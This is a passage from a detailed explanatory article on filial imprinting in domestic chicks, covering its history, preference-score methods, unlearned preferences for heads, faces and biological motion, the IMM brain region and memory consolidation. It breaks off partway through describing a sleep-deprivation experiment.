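# Filial imprinting and critical periods: how innate guidance and learning combine

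## What imprinting and critical periods are, and how they are studied

In filial imprinting, a young animal learns soon after hatching or birth to recognise a particular object, normally its mother, and to stay near it. Imprinting is easiest to see in domestic chicks, ducklings and goslings, which can walk soon after they hatch. It happens most readily early in life, and early researchers called the time when they thought it was possible the "critical period".

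In the laboratory, chicks can imprint on artificial objects. A day-old chick that has lived in darkness will try to reach a rotating red box with a lamp inside it, and after an hour or two it treats the box much as it would a hen. The chick snuggles up to the object and twitters softly, becomes restless and calls shrilly when the object goes away, and comes to avoid unfamiliar things (Bolhuis, 1991, *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*). Just fifteen minutes of exposure to a red box or a similar blue cylinder produces a preference that lasts at least two days (McCabe, 2026, *Filial Imprinting*).

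Nobody trained the chick to approach, twitter or call in distress, so those responses are innate, but its attachment to a red box can only have come from seeing one. Innate and learned influences are harder to separate in what chicks end up following, because they also hatch with preferences for some sights over others, and these affect the outcome.

### From Spalding to Lorenz

Douglas Spalding did the first careful experiments to settle a dispute about instinct. Psychologists such as Alexander Bain held that apparently instinctive skills might just be very fast learning in the first hours of life. Spalding (1902), in *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals*, first published in Macmillan's Magazine in 1873, describes how he ruled out that explanation for sight. He opened eggs that the chicks had begun to break and put small hoods on the birds before their eyes opened, or he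 let them finish hatching inside a flannel bag. One to three days later he let them see. Within minutes they were pecking at specks and insects, missing by no more than a hair's breadth.

Spalding's brief remarks on following already separate a general tendency to follow from the cue that directs it to the right object, a distinction that later work explored. Chicks would follow any moving thing as soon as they could walk, and by sight alone they were no more likely to follow a hen than a duck or a man. Their hearing was more selective. Nine chicks that had been kept in a flannel bag and had never seen a hen ran towards a box in which one was calling. Spalding concluded that chicks have an instinct to follow and that hearing attaches them to the right object.

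Spalding also noticed that timing mattered. Three chicks that he kept hooded until they were nearly four days old fled from him in terror when he uncovered them. He was sure that they would have run towards him a day earlier, and he attributed the change to the birds' own development. The sample was small, and he did not vary the length of hooding systematically, but his observation anticipated the idea of a critical period by sixty years.

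The ornithologist Oskar Heinroth reported something similar in geese in 1911. Greylag goslings from an incubator do not recognise adult geese as their own kind, and after even a short time with a human they follow the human instead, according to the Encyclopedia.com biography *Heinroth, Oskar August*. His follower Konrad Lorenz named the phenomenon *Prägung* (imprinting) in a 1935 paper that helped to found the study of animal behaviour as a branch of biology. Lorenz became known as the discoverer of imprinting, although Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2024) point out in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* that people had known of it for centuries and that he relied heavily on other people's observations.

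What Lorenz added was a theory. In his own English summary, Lorenz (1937), in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, set imprinting apart from ordinary associative learning on four grounds:

- It happens only in a definite and often very short period. For a young partridge he put this at a few hours.
- Once complete, it is "totally irreversible".
- It can fix the object of a behaviour long before the behaviour appears. A Muscovy drake that greylag geese had hatched lived normally among Muscovy ducks from its seventh week, yet ten months later it courted geese.
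- The animal that supplies the experience need not be the later target. Exposure to a parent can decide what kind of creature the grown bird will court.

Lorenz's main evidence for irreversibility was a single greylag gosling. He kept it among humans for over a week and then gave it to a turkey hen, which it followed for two weeks. Whenever Lorenz walked by, it left her for him, and it eventually abandoned her and waited at his front door for people to come out. This was a poor test of irreversibility because the turkey may never have been a serious rival. Lorenz himself suspected that the gosling stayed near her only for warmth and that she never really triggered its following response. Later experimenters did reverse chicks' preferences, so the strong form of the claim is false.

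Lorenz also observed that species differ. Newly hatched curlews from an incubator would only flee from their keeper, whereas greylag goslings accepted him. In his terms, the curlew hatches with a scheme of its proper companion, while the goose has to form one. Evolution can therefore shift the balance between what is built in and what is learned, even among birds that walk and feed themselves from the start.

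### What the terms mean

Lorenz thought that imprinting attached a bird's reactions to its species, and that the bird came to know individuals by ordinary learning. In current usage, as Bolhuis defines it, filial imprinting is the process by which a young animal's social behaviour becomes limited to a particular object or class of objects. By this definition, a chick that follows an object more and more vigorously has not shown imprinting unless it also prefers that object to something else. Sexual imprinting, the effect of early experience on the later choice of a mate, seems to be a separate though perhaps overlapping process with its own timing.

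A predisposition is a preference that an animal shows without having experienced the kind of thing it prefers. Some are simple, such as a preference for red over yellow or for objects of a certain size. Others involve a more complex arrangement of features, such as those of a head and neck. Experimenters look for predispositions in naive chicks, which are kept in the dark, or at least out of sight of the relevant stimuli, until the test.

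A sensitive period is the stretch of life in which an experience has its strongest effect on what the animal learns. "Critical period" is the stricter term, and implies that the same experience has no lasting effect before the period opens or after it closes. Lorenz had reason to favour sharp limits, because he compared imprinting with the development of a frog embryo, in which transplanted cells take on the character of their new surroundings only up to a certain stage. The ethologists Robert Hinde and Patrick Bateson later argued for "sensitive" because the behaviour of birds did not show such limits. "Sensitive period" also leaves open what ends the period, which could be a developmental clock or the learning itself.

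"Innate" is the most troublesome of these terms. Sluckin (1965), in *Imprinting and Early Learning*, called following innate in the limited sense that the young do not have to learn to do it. That use is defensible, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that experience played no part, because an animal has experiences before it hatches. Bolhuis describes Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on ducklings, which prefer the calls of their own species. That preference depended on the embryo hearing sounds in the egg within a certain period before hatching.

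The result bears on Spalding's nine chicks, which may well have heard a hen through the shell. He believed they had never heard one before, but he had taken the eggs from under a hen.

Experience can also allow a preference to emerge without teaching the animal what to prefer. Dark-reared chicks develop a preference for a stuffed hen over a red box only if something rouses them first. Two hours in a running wheel in complete darkness is enough, though this could not teach a chick what a hen looks like. In human babies, it is harder to separate what experience teaches from what it merely allows to emerge. Newborns look longer at an object that speeds up and then slows down, as a reaching hand does, than at one moving steadily, but Vallortigara concedes in *Born Knowing* that they might have learned this from moving their own hands in the womb.

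So a preference can reasonably be called "innate" if it does not come from experience of the thing preferred, even though other things that happen to the animal can affect whether the preference develops, and later experience can change it.

### The chick experiment and the preference score

The standard experiment keeps Spalding's precaution and adds a measurement. The eggs hatch in a dark incubator. When a chick is about a day old, the experimenter puts it in a running wheel facing one conspicuous object, such as the red box. The chick runs towards the box, but the wheel turns under it, so it gets no nearer. Exposure usually lasts an hour or two, sometimes with a recording of a hen's call to make the object more effective. The chick then goes back into the dark. Hours or a day later, the experimenter returns it to the wheel and presents the familiar object and a new one, either together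 or one after the other, to see which it prefers.

The result is a preference score, the percentage of the chick's approach that goes to the familiar object:

preference score = 100 × (approach to familiar object) ÷ (approach to familiar object + approach to novel object)

Suppose a chick turns the wheel 80 times towards the familiar object and 20 times towards the novel one. Its score is the percentage of turns towards the familiar object, which is 80. A score of 100 would mean that it ran only towards the familiar object, 0 that it ran only towards the novel one, and 50 that it had no preference. Untrained chicks have no familiar object, so experimenters report the percentage of turns towards one named object instead.

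The score does not measure how vigorously a chick runs. A sluggish chick with 8 turns one way and 2 the other also scores 80. This is deliberate, because a lively chick has not necessarily learned more than a quiet one. However, a chick that does not run at all scores 50, the same as one that runs hard and equally in both directions. A low score also does not always mean that a chick has learned nothing. After a brief exposure, chicks go through a phase in which they prefer something slightly different from what they have seen, which they could hardly do without having learned what they saw.

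A more serious difficulty is that chicks may prefer one object before training. If untrained chicks make 70 per cent of their turns towards a red object and 30 per cent towards a blue one, chicks trained on red might then make 75 per cent of their turns towards red, and chicks trained on blue 55 per cent towards blue. The red-trained chicks would seem to have learned well and the blue-trained chicks hardly at all, although training raised the preference for red by only 5 percentage points and the preference for blue by 25. Bateson and his colleague Jaeckel encountered this problem with flashing lights. Chicks trained on red and chicks trained on yellow each preferred their own colour, but the red-trained chicks did so more strongly, and untrained chicks had a small preference for red.

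One remedy is to choose objects that work equally well. McCabe and his colleagues designed the red box and the blue cylinder for this purpose. They train some chicks on each and check that the choice of training object makes no significant difference to the score. Another remedy is to test every chick before training and then expose it to whichever object it liked less, so that learning appears as a reversal of the chick's initial preference. In one experiment of this kind that McCabe describes, chicks directed an average of 39.8 per cent of their approach to the less-liked object before training and 73.0 per cent after two hours of exposure.

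Even with balanced objects, the score can miss part of what a chick has learned. Chicks trained for fifteen minutes and chicks trained for an hour scored about the same when they met nothing new between training and testing. But when the experimenters exposed the birds to the other object the next day, the original preference was harder to weaken in those trained for an hour.

### The brain, and a question about drives

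Four brain structures come up often in work on imprinting and birdsong. The pallium is the upper part of a bird's forebrain and corresponds broadly to the mammalian cortex and some neighbouring structures. The intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM, called IMHV in older papers) is the part of the pallium where a chick stores information about its imprinting object. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides of the brain before training do not imprint. HVC, which is a full name and not an abbreviation, is another region of the pallium, and songbirds need it to learn and produce song. The optic tectum is a visual centre in the midbrain that corresponds to the superior colliculus in mammals.

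Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides such structures according to where their content comes from. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he last revised in January 2026, the learning subsystem consists of the parts that start without useful content and acquire it during life. He includes more than 90 per cent of the human brain in it, including the cortex. The steering subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose genetically specified circuits supply drives, ready-made reactions and the signals that train the rest. Each subsystem receives its own sensory input. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, and Byrnes argues that the detector for that shape has to be in the steering subsystem. The visual cortex might well learn the same pattern, but which of its neurons will come to represent it is not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot wire those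 neurons to the circuit for running away. In the chick, this division would put the IMM in the learning subsystem and the optic tectum in the steering subsystem.

Imprinting raises the question of how genes can attach a drive to something the animal has yet to learn about. A circuit that makes a chick approach moving things is not hard to explain, since the genes can specify both the detector and the response. But the chick ends up wanting to be near one hen, or one red box, and its genes don't describe either. If Byrnes is right, they also can't specify which cells in the IMM will respond to that object once the chick has learned it. The drive still has to become linked to those cells, and in a chick this can happen within the first days of life.

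## What chicks prefer before they have learned anything

Chicks will imprint on a red box, but they prefer some objects to others when they have a choice. Even chicks that have never seen an animal tend to approach things that have a head, look like a face or move like a walking animal. These predispositions are far too broad to pick out a chick's own mother. They may still affect what it learns, because a chick that approaches animals rather than bushes and stones is more likely to be near a hen while it imprints.

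### The stuffed hen and its head

In their classic 1988 experiments on form, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave dark-reared chicks a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl (a wild relative of the domestic chicken) and various altered hens and other animals. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, report that the chicks preferred the intact fowl to a "texture hen", a box with small pieces of a hen's pelt stuck to it in random order. The two had the same colours and feathery texture, so the chicks must have been responding to how the parts fitted together.

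However, chicks had no preference between the intact hen and one that Johnson and Horn had taken apart and reassembled in an unnatural arrangement, as long as the head and neck stayed whole. They also did not prefer the whole hen to a hen's head on top of a box. Johnson and Horn concluded that the chicks were responding to the head and neck. The chicks also had no preference between the hen and a gadwall duck, or between the hen and a polecat, which preys on chickens. Johnson and Horn took this to mean that the attraction was not specific to the chick's own species.

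Both conclusions rest largely on experiments that found no preference among chicks for one object over another. The same feature might make both objects attractive, but they might also attract chicks for different reasons, or the experiment might have been too small to reveal a difference. Nobody had shown that chicks prefer a duck with a visible head to a duck without one.

Rosa-Salva and her colleagues therefore tested the role of the head directly. They hatched chicks in darkness, played them music in the dark a day later (explained below), and tested them at two days old. Each chick spent 30 minutes in a running wheel midway between two slowly rotating objects. The score was the percentage of wheel turns towards the object with a recognisable head.

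| Object with a recognisable head | Alternative | Chicks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed hen | Scrambled hen | 12 | 62.6 |
| Stuffed chick | Scrambled chick | 10 | 59.9 |
| Duck with its wings covered | Duck with its head covered | 11 | 66.4 |
| Polecat with its trunk covered | Polecat with its head covered | 14 | 50.2 |

The first three scores are significantly above 50. The duck result is the most informative because the two ducks had equal areas covered with black cardboard and differed only in which parts were hidden, whereas scrambling a hen breaks up the whole body along with the head. Ten of the eleven chicks ran further towards the duck whose head they could see.

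With the polecat, seven chicks ran further one way and seven the other. Rosa-Salva and her colleagues suggest that fear of a predator may have cancelled out the attraction of its head. Johnson and Horn's polecat may also have attracted chicks for some reason unrelated to its head. With only 14 chicks, the result is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 43 to 58, so it does not rule out a weak preference. There is now direct evidence that a duck's head attracts chicks, but not that a polecat's does.

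### Faces and simpler explanations

Heads have faces, and a face in its simplest form is two dark spots above a third. Rosa-Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara tested chicks with such schematic faces in 2010. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) reports that the chicks preferred them to other patterns that were equally symmetrical and looked just as much like solid objects.

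Chicks could approach faces without having a detector for them. A face has strong contrast, a particular mixture of coarse and fine detail, left-right symmetry and more features in its upper half than in its lower half. A chick with a general preference for any of these properties would tend to approach faces.

To control for contrast and detail, the researchers in the 2011 experiment scrambled a colour photograph of a woman's face into visual noise with the same colours and the same spatial frequencies (the amounts of coarse and fine detail in an image). They tested 40 chicks on their second day of life. The chicks had lived alone in lit cages, where they had seen light, food and walls but never a face, because the experimenters had covered their heads whenever they handled them. In a six-minute test, 29 chicks went to the face first and 11 to the noise. On average, the chicks spent 71 per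 cent of their choosing time near the face.

This result rules out colour and spatial frequency as explanations for the preference, but little else on its own, because the noise had no clear symmetry and did not look like an object, and the chicks saw only one photograph. A chick that liked any coherent object would have behaved the same way.

The schematic faces fill most of that gap. They consist of a few simple shapes, which an experimenter can rearrange while keeping everything else the same. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) describe two controls as essential. The first is an upside-down face, which has the same brightness and spatial frequencies as an upright one. The second is an asymmetric pattern, which helps separate a response to faces from a response to symmetry or to "top-heaviness", meaning more features in the upper half. In the 2010 experiments,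 chicks preferred the face-like pattern regardless of how many features were in each half, so top-heaviness does not explain their choice.

Symmetry does not explain the preference for the stuffed hen either. Chicks preferred the hen, which is only roughly symmetrical, to perfectly symmetrical boxes. They also found plainly lopsided hens as attractive as the intact one when the face was visible. In some circumstances, naive chicks even prefer asymmetrical patterns.

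Chicks have some simple preferences about form, such as a preference for hollow objects (Versace, Schill and colleagues, 2016, *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*). Dark eye spots might look a little like hollows, which could add to a face's appeal. But this resemblance could not explain why chicks choose one arrangement of the same spots over another.

The orientation of a schematic face matters to chicks, but in Johnson and Horn's experiments the orientation of the stuffed hen's head did not seem to, which is hard to explain with a single face detector. Neither a preference for top-heavy patterns nor a built-in template for an upright face would predict this result. The stuffed head may attract chicks partly through something other than the arrangement of eyes and beak, or the experiments may have missed a real difference.

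The evidence against the simpler explanations is good for schematic patterns but less complete for real heads. It suggests that chicks respond to a crude arrangement of features, and that a human face can also trigger this response.

### Movement

In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson reported that people can recognise a walking figure from a few moving points of light on its joints. These "point-light" displays remove shape, colour and texture, so experimenters can study movement on its own.

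Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed displays of this kind to 765 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark two hours later. Each chick then had six minutes in a runway with a screen at either end. It saw a single pair of displays, and about 95 chicks saw each pair. Every display had thirteen dots that moved at the same average speed:

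- **Walking hen:** the dots follow the joints of a hen filmed while walking.
- **Rigid motion:** the dots from one frame of the hen film turn together, like a solid object.
- **Random motion:** each dot moves independently in arbitrary directions.
- **Scrambled hen:** each dot moves exactly as it does in the walking hen, but from a shifted position, so that people no longer see a hen.
- **Walking cat:** the dots follow the joints of a filmed cat.

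The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the rigid or random dots. They showed no preference between the hen and either the scrambled hen or the cat, and they also preferred both of those to the rigid and random dots. So they were responding to a kind of movement that hens and cats share, and the dots did not need to form the outline of an animal. The lack of preference here is more convincing than in the stuffed-animal experiments, because the groups were much larger and the same method readily detected other preferences.

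Naive chicks are attracted to other signs of life besides walking. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review of how people and animals perceive living things, lists self-propelled movement, tested by Mascalzoni and colleagues in 2010, and changes of speed, tested by Rosa-Salva and colleagues in 2016. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2023), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, explain why these cues should be useful. An object that starts from rest, turns or speeds up without being pushed must have its own source of energy, and most such objects are animals. Speed alone is a less reliable cue, since a falling stone is also fast. Chicks have approached faster objects in some experiments and slower ones in others (Lemaire, Rosa Salva and colleagues, 2022, *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*).

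Lemaire and his colleagues also found that chicks prefer pairs of moving objects whose timing is unpredictable. *A spontaneous gravity prior* (Bliss, Vasas and colleagues, 2023) found that they prefer things that move upwards, which inanimate objects cannot keep doing on their own. But *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) found no preference for another plausible cue, objects that keep facing the same way relative to their movement. Vallortigara is an author of most of these motion studies, so experiments from other laboratories are especially valuable, and they have not always agreed.

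### Stimulation, and what it means for "innate"

Chicks develop the preference for a stuffed hen only after something rouses them, and running in the dark is one of several things that work. According to McCabe, handling a chick while moving it from the incubator to a running wheel is enough. Hampton and colleagues reported in 1995 that physical activity, handling and a hen's calls all worked, and that the preference appeared between two and five hours afterwards. The music in the 2019 experiments served the same purpose. Those chicks heard four 45-minute sessions of rhythmic fragments unrelated to a hen's sounds or appearance.

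This stimulation also has its own sensitive period, roughly 24 hours after hatching. Bolhuis and Horn found in 1997 that an anaesthetic could delay this period, so its timing depends on the state of the chick's brain and body as well as on its age.

It is less clear whether the preference for biological motion needs stimulation. Vallortigara and his colleagues put all their chicks on the treadmill, so they had no unstimulated group for comparison. Miura (2016) left the treadmill out in her doctoral thesis at Hokkaido University, *Development and function of biological motion preference*. Her untrained chicks showed no preference between a walking hen and a rotating one, a partial failure to replicate the 2005 result.

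Miura then gave other chicks two one-hour sessions with a point-light display before the test. Two-day-old males preferred the walking hen after watching any moving display, including a swinging pendulum pattern and randomly moving dots. A stationary pattern did not have this effect. Females preferred the walking hen only if they had already seen it. Chicks that had watched random dots and took the test on day 5 did not show the preference.

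The males could hardly have learned about walking from randomly moving dots. Novelty might partly explain why they chose the walking hen, but it does not explain the whole pattern, because males that had already seen the walking hen chose it too.

Several things could explain why Miura's untrained chicks differed from those in the 2005 study. She used a different strain and no treadmill, and her groups were much smaller, with those that watched moving displays averaging fewer than nine birds of each sex. The lack of a treadmill doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because Miura's chicks also walked a lot in front of the stationary pattern and developed no preference. Either the strains differ in what stimulation they need, or her groups were too small to show a weak preference.

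Handling, music and running in the dark all bring out the same preference for a stuffed hen, even though they have almost nothing in common and none of them shows the chick a head. This supports calling the preference "innate" in the limited sense that experience affects whether and when it appears, but not what the chick comes to prefer.

Because chicks need some stimulation before they show a preference, experimenters who protect them from every disturbance to keep them naive may find no preference and wrongly conclude that the species has none. Chicks outside the laboratory would rarely lack this stimulation, since almost any chick gets jostled or hears a hen soon after it hatches.

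### Size, colour, sex and breed

Chicks can also imprint on their siblings, which provide less warmth and protection than a mother. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) asked whether chicks' predispositions favour adults. Adults are larger, and photographs of wild jungle fowl showed that hens' heads are darker and redder than those of chicks. They therefore gave newly hatched chicks 20 minutes with one large square on one screen and five small squares of the same total area on another.

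When all the squares were red, 50 chicks spent an average of 67 per cent of their choosing time near the large one. When all were yellow, the average among 62 chicks was 48 per cent, and 22 of them never approached either screen. In a third test, 58 chicks chose between a large red square and small yellow ones, and spent 85 per cent of their choosing time near the large red one. When the colours were reversed, 55 chicks spent only 28 per cent of that time near the large yellow square. Colour therefore influenced the chicks' choices more than size did, although red was more attractive when the square was large.

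This fits the idea that chicks favour adults, but the evidence is indirect. The squares appeared against a white background on screens designed for human eyes, and red differed from yellow in brightness as well as hue. The chicks might have been drawn to darker things or to stronger contrast with the background. The experiment also did not test whether they would choose a hen over another chick.

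Males and females sometimes respond differently. In Miura's experiments, females that had watched random dots later preferred a walking hen to a walking cat. Males did not distinguish between the two, nor did the chicks in the 2005 study. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (2024), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues tested 240 chicks with pairs of point-light hens that walked either facing each other or back to back. Females spent slightly more time near the facing pair, while males had no preference. The researchers relate this to the species' mating system, in which females live in groups and males are more solitary.

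That result needs to be replicated before it can support strong conclusions. The effect in females was small (a fifth of a standard deviation, p = 0.03), and the researchers calculated that their test had only a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Neither sex showed a preference in its first choices.

Breed also affects this preference, mainly as a test goes on. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* (Versace and colleagues, 2017) compared three breeds, the Padovana, Polverara and Robusta, using the stuffed hen and its scrambled version. Averaged over the whole test, only the Polverara chicks seemed to have the predisposition. In the first five minutes, however, the chicks preferred the intact hen overall, and the breeds did not differ significantly. The breeds seem to start with much the same preference, which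 a single average over a long test could easily hide. They then seem to differ in how long they keep it, perhaps because some are quicker to explore the alternative.

### How a predisposition guides learning

If predispositions help chicks to imprint on the right thing, chicks should learn more about an object when it has the features they already favour. Miura and Matsushima (2016), in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*, tested this by separating what attracted the chick from what it had to learn. They showed each chick a red or yellow display for two hours in total, then let it choose between a plain red screen and a plain yellow one. The screens had no dots or movement, so any effect of the earlier exposure had to come from what the chick had learned about the display's colour.

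The first experiment compared five displays. Three used dots to show a walking hen, a rotating LEGO block or a stationary pattern. The other two were an ordinary video of the block and a plain coloured screen. Among the dot displays, chicks approached the walking hen most. Chicks that had watched the hen preferred its colour more strongly than did chicks that had watched the stationary dots. Their preference was also stronger than that of chicks that had watched the dot version of the block, but this difference was not statistically significant.

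The plain coloured screen and the video of the block worked about as well as the walking hen. So biological motion is not necessary for imprinting, and a large coloured surface can be enough. But biological motion made a weak stimulus, thirteen small dots, about as effective as a strong one.

A second experiment tested which aspect of the movement mattered. Four groups of ten chicks each watched a different red display: a video of a real chick, a point-light version of it, a scrambled version, or a chick-shaped set of dots that slid along without moving relative to each other. The sliding dots produced far fewer approaches and a much weaker preference for red than the walking chick did, while the scrambled version did not differ significantly from the walking chick. Because every group saw red, chicks' existing liking for that colour cannot explain the difference between groups.

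This result also suggests another explanation for why the scrambled hen worked in 2005. Vallortigara and his colleagues had proposed that chicks respond to "semi-rigid" motion, in which some points, such as two on the same limb, stay a fixed distance apart while moving relative to the rest. Miura and Matsushima's scrambled display changed the timing of the dots as well as their positions, so that no two dots moved in step. If chicks still learn well from it, the important cue may be how each dot moves rather than how the dots move together. The relations between dots may still contribute, however, because each group had only ten chicks and the averages were slightly lower for the scrambled display.

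The evidence is mixed on whether biological motion helps simply by keeping the chick close to the display. In the first experiment, chicks that approached the display more often did not later prefer its colour more, and among those that watched the walking hen, the correlation was negative. Miura and Matsushima point out that Bateson and Jaeckel found a positive correlation in 1974 with more than a hundred chicks, so their own groups may have been too small to show one.

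The last experiment tested whether inducing a preference for biological motion before imprinting would make the chicks learn better. Sixteen chicks first watched the sliding dots, and fifteen watched a stationary pattern. Both groups then spent 15 minutes with a red video of a real chick. The sliding dots strengthened the preference for biological motion, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they later preferred red.

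Within the group that had watched the sliding dots, however, chicks with a stronger preference for biological motion also tended to have a stronger preference for red (a correlation of 0.71). Miura and Matsushima take this as evidence that the induced preference helps a chick to imprint. It might equally mean that some chicks are more sociable or more active than others and so score higher on both tests. Comparing the groups is a better test of cause and effect, because the experimenters controlled which chicks developed the preference. The difference between groups was in the expected direction, but with 31 chicks and a deliberately brief exposure, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit.

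## How a chick learns one particular object

Predispositions can bring a chick close to a hen, but the chick still has to learn which hen is its mother. This learning, called imprinting, continues for hours, and the memory remains unstable for much of the following day.

### The first hour

The exposure time a chick needs depends on the objects it has to tell apart. Fifteen minutes is enough for the red box and the blue cylinder, which differ in both colour and shape. Two stuffed jungle fowl with similar plumage are much harder to distinguish. According to McCabe, chicks could tell them apart after four 50-minute sessions with one of the birds.

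An hour of training does not raise the score further, but it makes the preference harder to weaken. McCabe and his colleagues gave chicks 30 minutes with the other object the day after training, which lowered the scores of those trained for 15 minutes but had no significant effect on those trained for an hour.

The chicks with the extra 45 minutes may have remembered the first object better. They may also have become warier of unfamiliar objects and so learned less about the second one.

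The chick learns the object without getting food or warmth as a reward. Hoffman and his colleagues nevertheless tried to explain imprinting as classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a neutral thing because it occurs together with something that already matters to the animal. They proposed that movement already matters to the young bird. At first, ducklings in their experiments gave distress calls in front of a stationary object but not a moving one. After watching the object move, they stayed quiet even when it was still.

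Bolhuis counters that chicks also imprint on stationary objects. Some other property might play the same role as movement, but this is hard to test if an experimenter cannot show the object without that property.

An attractive property seems to help a chick learn about an object's other features. Van Kampen and De Vos showed chicks an object of a particular shape in either red or yellow, which chicks find less attractive. The chicks that saw the red object learned more about its shape. This may be because red holds a chick's attention better, but even then, a crude built-in preference for a color would be helping the chick learn about shape.

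### The preference for slight novelty

In 1973, Bateson proposed a model of the early phase in which chicks prefer something slightly different from the object they have seen, and McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, sets it out. Three things change as the chick watches the object:

- The familiar object becomes more attractive.
- Slight novelty also becomes more attractive, and for a while it is more attractive than the familiar object.
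- The chick gets better at telling objects apart, so a smaller and smaller difference is enough to make something look slightly new.

Eventually that difference shrinks to zero. Nothing then counts as slightly new, and the preference for the familiar object grows unopposed.

The model also predicts that the phase will come later when the two objects are more alike. A chick that has just started to learn about a red light might treat a yellow one as slightly new, but it would need more experience before an orange one appealed to it as much. Nobody has tested this prediction rigorously, because it is hard to make objects that differ by suitable amounts.

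The phase itself has better support. In 1974, Jackson and Bateson exposed chicks to a red or yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks pressed the pedal to see the new colour. After 30 minutes this tendency was weaker, and after an hour they chose the familiar colour.

This could help a chick recognise its mother from several angles. A chick that has mostly seen her from the side would find her back slightly new and tend to look at it. However, the pedal experiment used colours, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

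The chick would also have to learn that the side and the back belong to the same hen, and the timing of the views may help with this. Chantrey showed chicks two stimuli in turn, either for a few seconds at a time or in half-hour blocks, with the same total exposure. When the chicks later had to tell the two apart to get food, those that had seen them in rapid alternation learned more slowly, apparently because they had grouped the two together.

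Honey and Bateson found the same effect with side and back views of a model jungle fowl, using gentle heat as the reward. When a chick watches a hen turn round, grouping views that follow each other quickly would correctly link them to the same hen. This grouping did not appear in another experiment with different stimuli and conditions, so it may depend on those details.

### Evidence that the IMM stores the memory

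In 1979, Horn, McCabe and Bateson looked for the site of the memory by giving chicks radioactive uracil, which cells use to make RNA. RNA carries the instructions for making proteins, and lasting changes in neurons often need new proteins. The more a chick had learned, the more new RNA its IMM contained. Control experiments made it unlikely that sensory stimulation, movement or emotion explained the increase.

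That result identified a promising region but did not show that imprinting depends on it. Lesions provided stronger evidence that it does. Removing the IMM from both sides of the brain before training prevented imprinting, and removing it shortly after training left little of the preference. Damage to two other parts of the forebrain after training, including a visual area called the Wulst, had no such effect.

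In another experiment, researchers left the IMM intact but used a drug to block its NMDA receptors, which help strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. The drug prevented imprinting without detectably affecting the chicks' vision or movement. This makes it less likely that the lesions disrupted imprinting merely by cutting off visual information or making the chicks less active.

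McCabe, Horn and Bateson also tried to create a preference by stimulating the IMM directly. Through implanted electrodes, they gave each chick a total of five hours of electrical pulses, in bursts repeated either 1.5 or 4.5 times per second. They then placed each chick halfway along a two-metre track with a light at either end, one flashing 1.5 times per second and the other 4.5 times. The chicks tended to approach the light that flashed at the rate at which they had been stimulated. Stimulating either of two visual areas in the forebrain did not have this effect.

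The experiment shows that a pattern of activity in the IMM can direct a chick towards something it has never seen. But a flicker rate is much simpler than the appearance of a hen, so the experiment does not show that the IMM stores every feature of an imprinting object.

### Separating learning from the ability to learn

Many later studies found that the level of a substance in the IMM correlated with the preference score. Learning may have changed the level, or chicks with a certain level may have been better learners to begin with. McCabe also calls the second possibility a "predisposition", but it has no known connection with the preference for hen-like objects.

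He and his colleagues use a regression analysis to distinguish the two. They train chicks just long enough for some to score near 50 and others near 100. They then measure the substance in each chick and fit a line relating the substance's level to the score. The line's value at a score of 50 estimates the level in a chick that went through training but learned nothing. If that estimate matches the average in untrained chicks, there is no sign that handling, running or seeing the light affected the level. The value at 100 estimates the level in a chick that learned strongly.

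The next step is to compare how much the chicks vary:

variance in trained chicks = ρ² × variance in trained chicks + residual variance

Here ρ is the correlation between the level and the score, and the residual variance is the scatter around the line. Suppose the variance in untrained chicks is 100 and the correlation is 0.6, so ρ² is 0.36. If training does not affect the substance, the correlation reflects only differences between chicks that existed before training, and the trained chicks will also have a variance of 100. The line accounts for 36 of this and leaves a residual variance of 64.

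If learning changes the level, it adds to the existing variation, so the residual variance stays at 100 and the total variance rises to about 156. A residual variance well below the variance of untrained chicks therefore suggests a pre-existing ability to learn, while one at least as large suggests that learning changed the level.

McCabe and Horn applied this approach to Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after they become active. Chicks with higher scores had more Fos-containing cells in the IMM. The estimated number at a score of 50 was close to the average in untrained chicks, and the residual variance was slightly larger than the variance in untrained chicks, so the increase probably came from learning. But chicks that learned well had less of a small RNA molecule called miR-130b, and the residual variance was significantly lower than the variance in untrained chicks. This suggests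 that the level of miR-130b affects, or at least predicts, how well a chick will learn.

The method is better at ruling out a pre-existing ability than at proving one. Solomonia and McCabe (2015), in *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*, note that residual variance can fall even when learning did change the level, for example if the correlation is perfect. Variance estimates are also imprecise in small groups. The classification of CPEB-3, a protein that miR-130b helps to control, has also changed. McCabe attributed its increase to learning in his 2019 review, but his 2026 review lists two forms of it under the ability to learn well.

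### Sleep and the unstable memory

The number of neurons in the IMM that respond to the imprinting object rises within a few hours after training, falls back and then rises again, reaching two to three times its original level about a day after training began. In 2008, Jackson and colleagues tested whether this second rise depends on sleep.

The experimenters implanted electrodes in the chicks' brains and trained the chicks on the red box for two one-hour sessions. Five hours after training began, one group began six hours of undisturbed rest in the dark. The experimenters kept the other group from sleeping for long by slowly turning the running wheel for one minute every half hour. The two groups then swapped treatments for another six hours.

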